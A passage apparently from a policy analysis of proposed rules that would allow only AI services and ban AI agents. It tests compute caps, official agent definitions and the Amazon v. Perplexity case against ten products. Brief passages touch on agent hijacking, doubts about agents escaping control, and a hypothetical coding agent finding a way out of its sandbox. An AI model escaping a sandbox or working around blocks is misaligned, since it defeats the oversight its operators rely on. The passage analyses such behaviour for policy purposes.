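The speed limit is very high for a single product, equivalent to about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at full speed on one system's output. Aguirre estimates that o3 used up to 10^22 operations on each puzzle in a reasoning test, which would take 100 seconds at the limit. A competent person takes 10 to 100 seconds. The limit therefore keeps a system that uses this much computation from working much faster than people, but it would not affect an ordinary coding run.

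There is no evidence that any product on the panel uses a model above the training cap. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That is less than a tenth of the cap, so the cap would not have stopped any of these models.

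"Most" allows exceptions among the largest models. In the discussion thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov guesses that a model whose training Anthropic has postponed until January 2027 will take about 1.5 × 10^27 operations to train. If he is right, the cap would prohibit that model, but Anthropic could still sell Claude Code with its current models.

Kaplan's disclosure also shows a weakness in Aguirre's safe harbours. A developer can claim one just for using little computing power, below a threshold of at most a tenth of the caps. If legislators set it at exactly a tenth, many of the Claude models released in 2026 might qualify, provided they had no larger parent model. Anthropic could then avoid strict liability for Claude Code even though Claude Code is strong in all three properties.

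Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone could miss capable models, and that the company had recommended 10^25 since June, as IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The lower threshold would bring more models under supervision but would not ban them.

The total number of operations used in training, like a planning horizon, classifies models rather than products, and it doesn't show what the training was for. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text almost equally well after their initial training. Yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capabilities index, because reinforcement learning had added abilities that the text-prediction measure doesn't detect. A cap on total operations includes reinforcement learning, but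 it counts an operation used for predicting text the same as one used for practising long tasks.

### A cap a thousand times lower

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI draft a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban new training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs above 10^22 would need approval and monitoring. Further training of an existing model would be separately limited to 10^23.

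| Training operations | What the figure marks |
|---|---|
| 10^22 | Monitoring begins under MIRI's draft |
| 10^23 | MIRI's limit on further training of an existing model |
| 10^24 | MIRI's limit on new training |
| About 4 × 10^24 | DeepSeek-R1 |
| About 5 × 10^24 | gpt-oss-120B |
| 10^25 | Aguirre's threshold for reporting; Anthropic's recommended threshold for regulation |
| Below 10^26 | Most Claude models released in 2026 |
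| 10^27 | The cap in the tier scheme |

DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, both released in 2025 with downloadable weights, were somewhat behind the best models of the time, but the treaty would still have prohibited training either.

The draft would restrict products already on sale far less than its numerical limits suggest. Scher and colleagues want to preserve access to current AI and would exempt specific applications such as self-driving cars. All ten panel products could therefore stay on the market with the models they had when the treaty took effect, but their sellers could improve those models only a little. For example, Cognition could still adapt another company's model for Devin, but only using fewer than 10^23 operations, less than a thousandth of the 10^26 that Anthropic mentions.

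This leniency assumes that existing models are safe enough to keep. Writing in 2025, Scher and colleagues stress that governments must act before anyone trains a dangerous system, because afterwards they would have to control its use as well as its training. A treaty that took effect now would leave much more capable models in circulation than one that took effect then, so its drafters might want to reconsider the exemption.

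Any fixed cap also weakens as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability has fallen threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^24 in just over four years. They therefore also propose restricting research on better algorithms. backslashN thinks Anthropic's figures are bad news for agreements of this kind, which rely on monitoring large clusters of chips, because a secret project may need fewer chips than the agreements' designers assumed.

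The draft would also let companies make existing models more autonomous. Its definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes any that don't change a model's parameters, such as prompting. Adding a new scaffold or removing an approval prompt doesn't change the parameters either. A company could give an old chat model a command line and leave it running overnight without exceeding any of the training limits. To prevent this, governments would still need a rule about what the product does.

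## How existing laws and official frameworks define AI agents

No government has enacted a services-only rule, and Forkast's *What is agent compliance* (2026) reports that no country has passed a comprehensive statute on agents. Officials have still had to describe agents for other purposes, such as informing consumers, securing computers and planning an industry. A definition for these purposes can be broad without much harm because a wrongly included product usually faces only extra paperwork, whereas a prohibition with the same wording would take that product off the market.

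### The EU's definition of an AI system

The EU's AI Act does not define agents. It defines an AI system as a system that operates with "varying levels of autonomy" and infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence its surroundings. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that agents are not a separate category and that this definition and the one for general-purpose models are enough to cover them.

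A system needs only a little independence to qualify, so the definition covers all ten panel products, including Copilot inline completion. It also covers machine translation, the standard example of a service. A ban that used this definition would therefore prohibit AI services as well as AI agents, though it would spare most ordinary software. The law firm Linklaters, in *AI know it when AI see it*, takes some assurance from the Commission's guidelines that many "traditional" computing systems fall outside the definition.

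Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, worries, conversely, that the definition may not capture agents' autonomous actions (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*). It mentions outputs, such as content and decisions, but not actions. But a tool call is an output that the scaffold then executes, so the Commission's reading seems sound, though the Commission calls its views preliminary.

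For most panel products, the Act mainly requires disclosure. Since 2 August 2026, its transparency rules have applied to agents that interact with people or generate content. A Dot that writes to a radio station to decline an interview would probably have to make clear that it is an AI. Staufer and colleagues found that most agents don't disclose this to users or third parties by default, so many sellers would need to change their products to comply. The Act also bans harmful manipulation, but that ban depends on what a system does to people, regardless of how autonomous it is.

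Autonomy matters more in the Act's rules for models. The Commission can designate a general-purpose model as a systemic risk, and the model's level of autonomy or use of tools can determine whether it does. The developer must then assess and manage the risks, including those from agentic use, but can keep selling the model. Like a compute cap, the designation applies to models rather than products.

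### Guidance from Singapore and the United States

In January 2026, Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, published guidance specifically for agents. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) says there is "no consensus on what defines an agent" and instead lists common features: some independent planning and action, over multiple steps, towards a goal the user has defined. Web searches count as actions, so the description fits deep research as well as Devin. Copilot is the only product in the panel that doesn't fit it.

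The reference to the user's goal would cause problems in a statute. Devin works on the job it is given, but a Dot can find a task the user never thought of. OpenAI could therefore argue that a Dot is not an agent when it acts on its own observation, which is the behavior that matters most under a services-only rule.

The framework is more useful where it separates an agent's "action-space", meaning what it may do, from its autonomy, meaning how far it decides when and how to act. For autonomy, IMDA adapts the five-level scale by Feng and colleagues but drops the consultant level, leaving four levels of human involvement. The framework singles out computer-use agents because they can do anything a person can do with a computer and a browser.

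IMDA recommends limits on tools and access, human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regular audits to check that approvers are still paying attention. It considers constant oversight of every agent impractical at scale. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes a May update that added case studies on multi-agent systems and on people's tendency to trust automation too much. A business could follow all this advice and still use any product on the panel.

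The US government's work concentrates on security. In January 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency NIST, asked companies and researchers how to protect agents from attack (NIST, *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*). CAISI described systems that take "autonomous actions that impact real-world systems or environments" and may be open to hijacking, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

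That description clearly fits seven of the ten products. Deep research and Kosmos are debatable because they deliver reports, and Copilot changes nothing until the programmer accepts a suggestion. Without the words "AI agent systems" in front of it, the description would also fit a thermostat. CAISI did not need to exclude thermostats because it was asking for advice, not deciding which products were lawful. NIST has also started an agent standards initiative that covers industry standards, open-source protocols, and research on security and identity. Its stated aim includes "trusted adoption", which implies that agents will stay on sale.

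### California's attempt at a statutory definition

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1106* (2026) comes closer to distinguishing agents from other AI. It would require the state's emergency office to consider agents when it analyses AI threats to critical infrastructure, but it would not restrict the sale of agents. The state Senate passed an earlier version by 39 votes to none.

The June version of the bill defined agentic AI as "stochastic" AI, meaning AI whose outputs depend partly on chance, with three abilities. The system must be able to pursue multistep or abstract objectives by dividing or delegating the work, and to act, for instance by using external tools or making purchases. It must also be capable of "egressing the network or shell", which seems to mean reaching beyond its own or the user's network or command line. The bill exempted any system that "can respond only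 to direct task prompts" and has no access to a network or command line.

This exemption comes closer than anything else in these measures to a legal definition of a service, but it is very narrow. Deep research would not qualify because it searches the web. Under a strict reading, even Copilot might not qualify, because it sends nearby code to GitHub's servers. Copilot would still fall outside the main definition because it doesn't pursue multistep objectives. A Breeze agent that only tidied records inside HubSpot might also fall outside that definition, but one that could email customers would not.

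In its analysis of *SB 1106* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the definition "neither simple nor broad". It cited three objections from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group: some agents are not stochastic, a system should not need all three abilities to count, and the network criterion will probably become outdated. The first objection also points to a loophole, because developers can set a language model to choose the most likely token every time. A seller could then claim that its agent was no longer stochastic, even though it could do all the same things.

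The group's replacement is also flawed because it would apply only to systems "with multiple coordinated AI agents". It would cover Kosmos, which runs several agents in parallel, but perhaps not Comet.

The committee suggested covering systems that "autonomously or semi-autonomously" divide up tasks, adapt to changing conditions, and choose or carry out actions towards complex objectives. The word "semi-autonomously" would cover products that ask permission, so Claude Code would be an agent even in Manual mode. Self-driving cars would probably be agents as well. This breadth is acceptable in a risk analysis, and the committee had a reason to want it, because a later law can narrow a broad term more easily than it can widen a narrow one.

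The practice carries a risk, however, because a definition of agents could spread to other laws, as California's definition of AI did. That definition took effect in January 2025 and appeared in 13 code sections 18 months later. If a legislature borrowed a definition that was made broad for an inventory and used it in a prohibition, the prohibition would be just as broad.

BillTrack50, which tracks legislation, summarises a second Californian bill as excluding AI systems and autonomous agents from the meaning of "person" in the state's open-government laws. The legislature sent the bill to the governor on 28 August, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026). Under this bill, a Dot could not request public records in its own right, but its user could still have it draft the request.

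### China's policy on agents

Three Chinese government bodies issued guidelines on 8 May 2026 to promote and regulate agents, as Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reported. The translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* defines agents as systems "capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution". Both this translation and Sinocism's call agents an important form of AI "products and services". Chinese policy therefore treats an agent as a kind of service, as Drexler does.

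The definition covers nine of the ten products if "memory" includes what a system retains during a run. If the definition requires memory between runs, it might not cover deep research.

The guidelines classify decisions rather than products. Only the user can make some decisions, others need the user's authorisation, and the agent may make the rest. The user must always keep the right to know and the final say. In the discounted television example, a Dot could presumably notice the sale by itself but would need authorisation to request the refund. Regulators still have to determine which decisions belong in each group.

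How strict the rules are depends on where people use the agent. Agents in sensitive sectors may face registration, testing and product recalls, while those used for office work and entertainment are subject mainly to self-assessment and industry rules. Claude Code could therefore face stricter rules in a hospital than in a design studio. Geopolitechs adds that many Chinese experts doubt scenarios in which agents escape control, because people can impose computing quotas, spending ceilings and shutdowns. Drexler's definition of a service includes much the same limits, but here they are a reason to allow agents.

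Separate Chinese rules on humanlike AI did lead companies to withdraw products called "agents". The rules took effect on 15 July 2026 and apply to services that imitate human traits for sustained emotional interaction. China Money Network's *China's New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026) reports that ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, two popular chat apps, disabled their custom agents as the date approached. Tencent had removed a similar feature in June, and users protested about losing their chat histories.

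The rules exempt workplace assistants and customer-service bots, so they probably wouldn't apply to any product in the panel. But Qwen planned to end its broader agent functions as well as its humanlike ones. A seller facing a services-only rule might likewise withdraw a whole feature to avoid arguing about which parts were lawful.

China's highest court has addressed autonomy through liability rules. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, explains that a provider of generative software is liable only if it is at fault. The official commentary adds that greater autonomy raises the duty of care on developers and providers relative to users. By that reasoning, OpenAI would owe more care for a Dot than for an agent that asks before each step. Courts can apply this standard without deciding where services end and agents begin.

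### Whether any of these definitions could support a ban

The table applies each definition's wording to the panel. It uses the June text of the California bill and counts what a system retains during a run as memory under the Chinese guidelines. "Covered" means only that a product fits the definition, since none of the five measures prohibits a product for fitting it.

| Product | EU: AI system | Singapore: agent | US: CAISI's description | California: June bill | China: agent |
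|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot inline completion | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Devin | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Claude Code | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| OpenAI Codex | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| ChatGPT agent | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Perplexity Comet | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
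| ChatGPT deep research | Covered | Covered | Debatable | Covered | Covered |
| Kosmos | Covered | Covered | Debatable | Debatable | Covered |
| HubSpot Breeze agents | Covered | Covered | Covered | Depends on its outside access | Covered |
| OpenAI Dots | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The European definition is unsuitable for a ban because it covers even autocomplete. The other four meet the minimum requirement of excluding autocomplete, but they classify nearly everything else as an agent. A ban based on Singapore's or China's wording would remove every coding agent and two research tools that do little except write reports.

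Approval prompts hardly affect these results, because the definitions mostly concern what a system can do. A seller couldn't comply by switching off the unattended mode, although that would work under several of the researchers' tests. CAISI's phrase comes closest to a workable boundary because it requires an effect on other systems. A legislature would still have to define "impact" and decide whether an action remains "autonomous" after a person approves it.

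### Official calls for human control

On 30 November 2026 the UK's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026). Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham has indicated that these principles should come before a British AI bill, Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

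This would require different things of a panel product depending on what "control" means. If a person must be able to stop the system, most of the panel already qualifies. Users can pause a Dot, for instance, though HubSpot might have to add or document a way to stop a Breeze agent during a run. If a person must approve each consequential action, Claude Code's default auto mode would fail. Kosmos might pass even this stricter version, since few of its actions affect anyone else. Burnham's warning about self-improvement suggests that he worries more about AI that builds AI than about shopping assistants.

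Microsoft has drafted a more specific code for its own models that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). A model must accept shutdown and fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft published the draft in September but had not yet used it in training. It plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

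Microsoft owns GitHub, but such a code would have little effect on Copilot's inline completion, because each run lasts about a second. It would matter more for a coding agent. If Codex needed to download a library to repair a fault and its sandbox blocked the download, Microsoft's rule would require the model to report that it couldn't finish, even if it had found another way out of the sandbox.

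The code concerns whether the model tries to avoid being stopped, so a stop button alone would not satisfy it. The code would still permit an agent that worked alone for a week, provided the agent obeyed an order to stop. Neither Burnham nor Microsoft is asking for a rule that would allow only AI services.

### Amazon's lawsuit over Comet

The main court case about a computer-use agent began in November 2025, when Amazon sued Perplexity over shopping on Amazon.com by the assistant in its Comet browser. Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and stay on the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Comet's assistant entered customers' accounts without identifying itself. Perplexity chose not to identify the assistant in the user-agent string, a short label that browsers normally send to websites, so Amazon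 could not easily tell the assistant from a human customer and block it.

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1980s federal anti-hacking law, and on a similar Californian law. The federal law prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. A company that sues under it must also show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year, and Amazon cited the hours its staff had spent on tools to detect and block Comet. *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports Perplexity's reply that Amazon wanted an "alarming expansion" of a law against breaking and entering.

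Amazon won the first ruling on 9 March 2026, when a federal judge in San Francisco ordered Perplexity to keep its Comet assistant out of Amazon customers' accounts while the case continued. The judge, who had earlier called the decision close, reasoned that Comet had the customers' permission but not Amazon's. An appeals court suspended the order and then cancelled it on 4 August. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that this was the first federal appeals court to consider how the anti-hacking law applies to agents.

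Perplexity had said that its assistant "behaves like an efficient human shopper". Amazon quoted this as an admission that the assistant acts autonomously, and argued that Perplexity was responsible because Perplexity's servers directed each step. Perplexity compared the assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in an address at checkout, and said the assistant was only software, with no intention apart from the customer's. The comparison with a human shopper supported Perplexity's claim that the assistant worked for the customer, but it was also Amazon's best evidence that the assistant was more than a browser.

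The appeals court based its decision on how the software was connected. Comet runs on the customer's computer, which exchanges data with Amazon. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions from them, so Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) concluded that the customer accesses Amazon's computers with the assistant's help, because the law punishes "whoever" gains access and the assistant is "a tool, not a person". Smith also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary customers to prosecution for helping Perplexity break in.

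The assistant's autonomy barely affected this result, because the law depends on who entered a computer and whether they had permission. Amazon could have made the same complaint about an unidentified visitor even if the customer had approved every click. There would have been no case if the assistant had identified itself and Amazon had allowed it in, even if it had then shopped for hours without supervision.

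The reasoning might even be less favourable to a more cautious design. ChatGPT agent identified itself and asked before buying, but its browser ran in OpenAI's cloud, so OpenAI's machines contacted the shop directly, unlike Perplexity's. A court could find that OpenAI had gained access and Perplexity had not, although Comet scored higher for autonomy. The same question could arise for Devin and Dots, which also have their own cloud computers.

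Smith stressed that the decision was narrow. It concerned a temporary order, so the case returned to the lower court. It did not create a general legal status for agents, and it left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws, or under the anti-hacking law if the evidence showed that it had more control over the assistant. Amazon may still restrict its customers' use of agents through its terms of service. To enforce those terms, it would have to be able to tell when a customer was using an agent, and the anti-hacking claim has not so far given it a way to make Perplexity identify Comet's assistant.

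## How much of the market each rule would prohibit

Most of the official definitions class nearly the whole panel as agents, but no company has to withdraw a product just because it fits one of them. A services-only rule would require companies to withdraw any product it classed as an agent. The table shows the verdicts from the five tests. P means permitted, D means it depends on the mode, X means prohibited, and a dash means any entry would be a guess.

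| Rule | Copilot | Devin | Claude Code | Codex | ChatGPT agent | Comet | Deep research | Kosmos | Breeze | Dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded task, time and resources | P | D | D | D | D | D | P | P | D | X |
| No running of its own code | P | X | X | X | X | P | D | X | P | X |
| Read-only | P | X | D | D | X | X | P | X | D | X |
| Writing only in a sandbox | P | D | D | D | X | X | P | P | X | X |
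| Reversible actions only | P | D | D | D | X | X | P | P | D | X |
| No payments or outside messages | P | D | D | D | D | D | P | P | D | D |
| Ban from L5 | P | P | D | D | P | D | D | X | D | D |
| Ban from L4 | P | X | D | D | D | X | D | X | D | X |
| Ban from L3 | P | X | D | D | D | X | X | X | X | X |
| Planning ban with its capability threshold | P | P | P | P | P | P | P | P | P | P |
| Planning over hours, any capability | P | X | X | X | — | — | P | X | — | X |
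| Cap on actions, with a list of safe ones | P | X | D | D | X | X | D | D | D | X |
| Tiers for autonomy, generality and intelligence | P | X | D | D | X | X | X | P | P | X |
| Training cap of 10^27 operations | P | P | P | P | P | P | P | P | P | P |

Only two rows, the planning ban with its capability threshold and the training cap, were proposed as prohibitions. On present evidence, neither would remove any of the ten products from the market. Osogami's cap on actions and the tier scheme were also proposed as regulation, but they set conditions for selling a system rather than banning agents outright. Each of the other rows takes a criterion that was not proposed as a ban and treats it as one.

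Copilot passes in every row, so none of these rules would prohibit autocomplete. Dots have the worst results, with an X in ten of the 14 rows. Claude Code and Codex always get the same verdict, usually a D, because customers can choose anything from close supervision to almost none.

### Removing a mode or removing a product

A D leaves the legislature to choose between prohibiting only the offending mode and prohibiting any product that offers one. Under a ban starting at L5, Anthropic would have to remove Claude Code's bypassPermissions mode if the law prohibited only the mode, or withdraw Claude Code if it prohibited the product. Prohibiting only the mode would take less away from users, but compliance would be harder to inspect.

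The two versions give each rule a low figure, which counts only the Xs, and a high figure, which also counts the Ds and any dashes. For example, the bounded-task rule has one X, for Dots, and six Ds, so its figures are 1 and 7.

Two of the rules remove nothing. For the others, the low figures range from 0 to 6 and the high figures from 7 to 9. A legislature that adopted any of these other rules and banned every product with an offending mode would therefore remove most of the panel.

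### Counts for the AI Agent Index

Ten hand-picked products are a small sample. The AI Agent Index offers a larger one, with 12 chat products, 5 browser products and 13 enterprise products.

For the bans based on autonomy levels, the counts below use a product's own rating where available and its group's range otherwise. The low figure counts products whose range starts at or above the banned level, and the high figure counts all products whose range reaches it. For the other rules, the counts apply the verdict on Comet to every browser product and the verdict on Breeze to every enterprise product. ChatGPT agent has its own verdict, and the other 11 chat products are counted under the verdict that Claude Code and Codex share.

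An ordinary chat assistant could comply with the code-running rule by no longer running code, so the rule's low figure includes only the four products that Staufer and colleagues describe as command-line agents.

| Rule | Panel of 10, low | Panel of 10, high | Index of 30, low | Index of 30, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded task, time and resources | 1 | 7 | 0 | 30 (100%) |
| No running of its own code | 6 | 7 | At least 4 (13%) | 12 (40%) |
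| Read-only | 5 | 8 | 6 (20%) | 30 (100%) |
| Writing only in a sandbox | 4 | 7 | 19 (63%) | 30 (100%) |
| Reversible actions only | 3 | 7 | 6 (20%) | 30 (100%) |
| No payments or outside messages | 0 | 7 | 0 | 30 (100%) |
| Ban from L5 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 18 (60%) |
| Ban from L4 | 4 | 9 | 4 (13%) | 22 (73%) |
| Ban from L3 | 6 | 9 | 17 (57%) | 30 (100%) |
| Planning over hours, any capability | 5 | 8 | — | — |
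| Cap on actions, with a list of safe ones | 4 | 9 | 6 (20%) | 30 (100%) |
| Tiers for autonomy, generality and intelligence | 5 | 7 | 6 (20%) | 17 (57%) |

A ban starting at L4, for example, would prohibit between 4 and 22 products. The low figure includes 4 of the 5 browser products, which generally range from L4 to L5. It leaves out OpenAI's Atlas browser, which goes as low as L2. The high figure includes all 5 browser products, all 13 enterprise products and 4 chat products. Even Salesforce's Agentforce, which has a lower ceiling than most enterprise products, reaches L4, according to the AI Agent Index's *Agentforce* entry. The 4 chat products that reach L4 or higher are Claude Code, ChatGPT agent, and both ChatGPT and Perplexity through their deep research modes.

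A ban starting at L5 would not prohibit Atlas, Agentforce, Claude Code or ChatGPT agent, but it would prohibit 4 + 12 + 2 = 18 other products. That count is probably too high because it includes every other enterprise product, and some may not reach L5. Staufer and colleagues name only six enterprise platforms whose agents run without any human involvement, and separately describe Breeze as doing so. Adding the two deep research modes, Comet, and Browser Use, which works much like Comet, brings the number of products with individual evidence of reaching L5 to 11.

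The ban from L3 has a low figure of 17, which includes the 13 enterprise products, because enterprise agents usually operate at L3 or above once deployed, and 4 other products. The sandbox rule prohibits 19 products outright: ChatGPT agent, the 5 browser products and the 13 enterprise products. For rules with a low figure of 6, the products counted are ChatGPT agent and the 5 browser products.

The tier scheme's high figure of 17 excludes the enterprise products because it relies on the verdict that Breeze is narrow. But Staufer and colleagues included Breeze in the Index as a general-purpose agent. If a regulator agreed with them, the figure would be 30.

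The AI Agent Index refers to 13 agents with "frontier levels of autonomy", which would be 43% of the total, but this is not a count of the products that a ban starting at L4 would affect. The 13 include Codex, which the index rates no higher than L3.

### What the Index leaves out

A product had to reach at least L2, have write access to a computer and handle general tasks to enter the AI Agent Index. A ban on write access would therefore affect all 30 products because of how they were selected, so the count doesn't measure the ban's effect on the wider market. The same problem applies to the planning test, because the index also required long-term planning. Staufer and colleagues checked for it partly by asking whether an agent could make three tool calls alone. If a law used that threshold, almost any agent would count as a long-term planner.

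The Index covers a set of prominent agents and does not include plain services such as machine translation. The rules would therefore prohibit a much smaller share of all AI products than of the agents in the Index.

The Index also leaves out coding-only tools such as Devin, the code editor Cursor and GitHub Copilot's agent, all of which Staufer and colleagues considered. This makes the count for the code-running rule too low, since that rule would prohibit most coding agents outright. The Index predates Dots and still includes Atlas, which OpenAI has since discontinued.

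Finally, every product counts once. ChatGPT has the same weight as a workflow builder that few people outside corporate IT departments have heard of.

### How much use each restriction would affect

Anthropic's study of how people supervise agents gives a rough idea of how the rules would affect use of Anthropic's own products. The last row below comes from figures Anthropic published in August 2026.

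| Restriction | What Anthropic measured | Share affected |
|---|---|---|
| A 30-minute limit on each run | Claude Code runs, early January 2026 | More than 0.1% |
| A person's approval for irreversible actions | Tool calls through the public API | 0.8% |
| A person's involvement in every action | Tool calls through the public API | At least 27% |
| No bypassPermissions mode | Interactive Claude Code sessions, mid-2026 | About 25% |

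The 27% is what remains after Anthropic's upper bound of 73% for calls with a person involved.

The rules differ greatly in how much use they would affect. One tool call in 125 is irreversible, so a rule requiring a prompt before such calls would normally not interrupt a run as short as the 12-step scikit-learn repair. Deleting bypassPermissions would change about one session in four.

The figure for the 30-minute limit understates what users would lose. A 45-minute run is 60 times as long as the median run of about 45 seconds, so the longest runs account for far more than 0.1% of the time agents spend working. They probably also include many of the jobs users would least like to do by hand.

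### Revenue and users

Revenue is harder to divide than tool calls. Anthropic told the US securities regulator that its run-rate revenue, which projects a full year's revenue from a shorter recent period, was about $81 billion on 31 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). It was above $65 billion at the end of July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026), and just over $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to the Chinese finance site 东方财富网's *不到一年增长超七倍 Anthropic年化收入突破650亿美元* (2026). That is almost ninefold growth in ten months, but Anthropic warned in the filing that growth may slow sharply, according to Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (2026).

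The $81 billion covers all of Anthropic, including chat subscriptions and model access sold to other companies, so it is only an upper limit on Claude Code's revenue. Some of those companies build agents with the models, so a services-only rule would also reduce Anthropic's revenue from model access, by an amount that can't be calculated from the total.

OpenAI's revenue is just as hard to separate. More than 65% of it comes from consumer subscriptions, according to 东方财富网, and one subscription can pay for ordinary chat, deep research, Codex and Dots. A subscriber who lost Codex might cancel or keep paying for the rest. OpenAI doesn't disclose Codex revenue separately from ChatGPT, its business plans or API use (Amplifying, 2026).

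Codex's user numbers are clearer. Amplifying put them at more than 5 million a week in June 2026. OpenAI says about 20% are not developers, which would be roughly a million people, and that this group is growing more than three times as fast as the developers. A ban on coding agents would affect many people who don't write software for a living. That growth also weakens the argument that a coding agent is a narrow tool for one profession.

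Amplifying estimated that Claude Code was downloaded about 9 million times a week in October 2026 from npm, a public library of software packages. Downloads are a poor guide to the number of users, because automated systems can install the same program repeatedly. Codex's daily npm downloads once rose 30- to 50-fold for a single week, which new customers alone can't explain.

Revenue would be a more direct measure for a company that sells little except a coding agent. But adding such companies' sales to those of the model developers would count some money twice. For instance, HubSpot's Breeze agents run only on OpenAI's models, so part of what a business pays HubSpot becomes revenue for OpenAI. Sales would also understate what a ban would remove in the case of Muse, because Meta gives it away.

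These totals suggest which rules would be the most expensive, but they don't yield a percentage of revenue for any rule. Only the bans on running code and on planning over hours have an X for both Claude Code and Codex. Under every other rule, a version of both products could still be sold legally if the law removed only the modes that break the rule.

### Which products could survive a redesign

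The low figures assume that companies only switch off modes. They could also change the products themselves.

If time and spending were limited and standing assignments expired, the low figure for the bounded-task rule would fall from 1 to 0. Users would lose some convenience, since an agent would stop watching their internet bill if they forgot to renew the assignment. They would lose more under a strict limit on run length. If Edison had to stop Kosmos after eight hours, the last third of a full run would be lost unless a scientist started a second run from the first one's report.

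If a ban started at L5, Dots could remain legal by asking users for approval, and Kosmos could do so by pausing once to let a scientist choose which hypotheses to pursue. Agentforce would need little change because it can already ask for approval and its users can decline an action. Approvals alone would not satisfy a ban starting at L4, so Cognition would have to make Devin consult its users about the substance of the work.

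Approving an agent's action can cost more than the action itself. The AI Agent Index lists a price of $5 for 100 Agentforce actions, or five cents each. An employee who costs $30 an hour and takes ten seconds to approve an action adds about eight cents. If only irreversible actions needed approval, and they made up 0.8% of all actions, as in Anthropic's data, the average added cost would be less than a tenth of a cent per action. The share is probably higher for customer-service agents, because they send many messages that can't be recalled.

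For coding agents, the best available measure of a rule's effect is the ninefold increase in uninterrupted work that Anthropic reports since Manual mode stopped being the default. A rule that restored manual approval would presumably reverse most of that increase. People would have to give the agents more attention, but the figure doesn't measure how much less software they would produce.

A ban on automatic starts would affect Breeze, Dots and the scheduled versions of ChatGPT agent. Businesses could keep some of the automation. According to HubSpot's developer documentation, the tools that a HubSpot agent uses are workflow actions, which developers can also make available in ordinary workflows. A company could therefore have a fixed workflow update a record whenever a customer fills in a form, but it would lose the agent's ability to choose a different action for an unusual customer. Dots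 would lose more, because they could no longer find their own tasks.

Some products could comply by leaving the last step to a person. The AI Agent Index's *Zapier Agents* entry lists drafting replies to customers as an advertised use. An employee could send those drafts, so a ban on outside messages would still allow this use. Codex already had a version that a read-only rule could allow. According to the Index's *Codex* entry, the command-line program could only read files until the user marked a folder as trusted or approved an edit. Under the rule, programmers would have to copy every suggested change into their files themselves.

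Browser agents could not work under a read-only rule, because they do everything by clicking and typing. Perplexity could keep selling Comet as a browser with an assistant that explains pages, but it would have to remove the agent, which the AI Agent Index lists as part of a $20 subscription.

One study comes close to measuring what Perplexity's customers would lose under a services-only rule. It found that the company's paid agent did better than its older, free assistant, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity co-authored the study that praises its own AI agents*. This is the right comparison because the assistant is roughly what such a rule would leave. But three of the study's four authors work for Perplexity, and the data are Perplexity's own, so the result needs independent confirmation.

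### Whether people would lose "surprisingly little"

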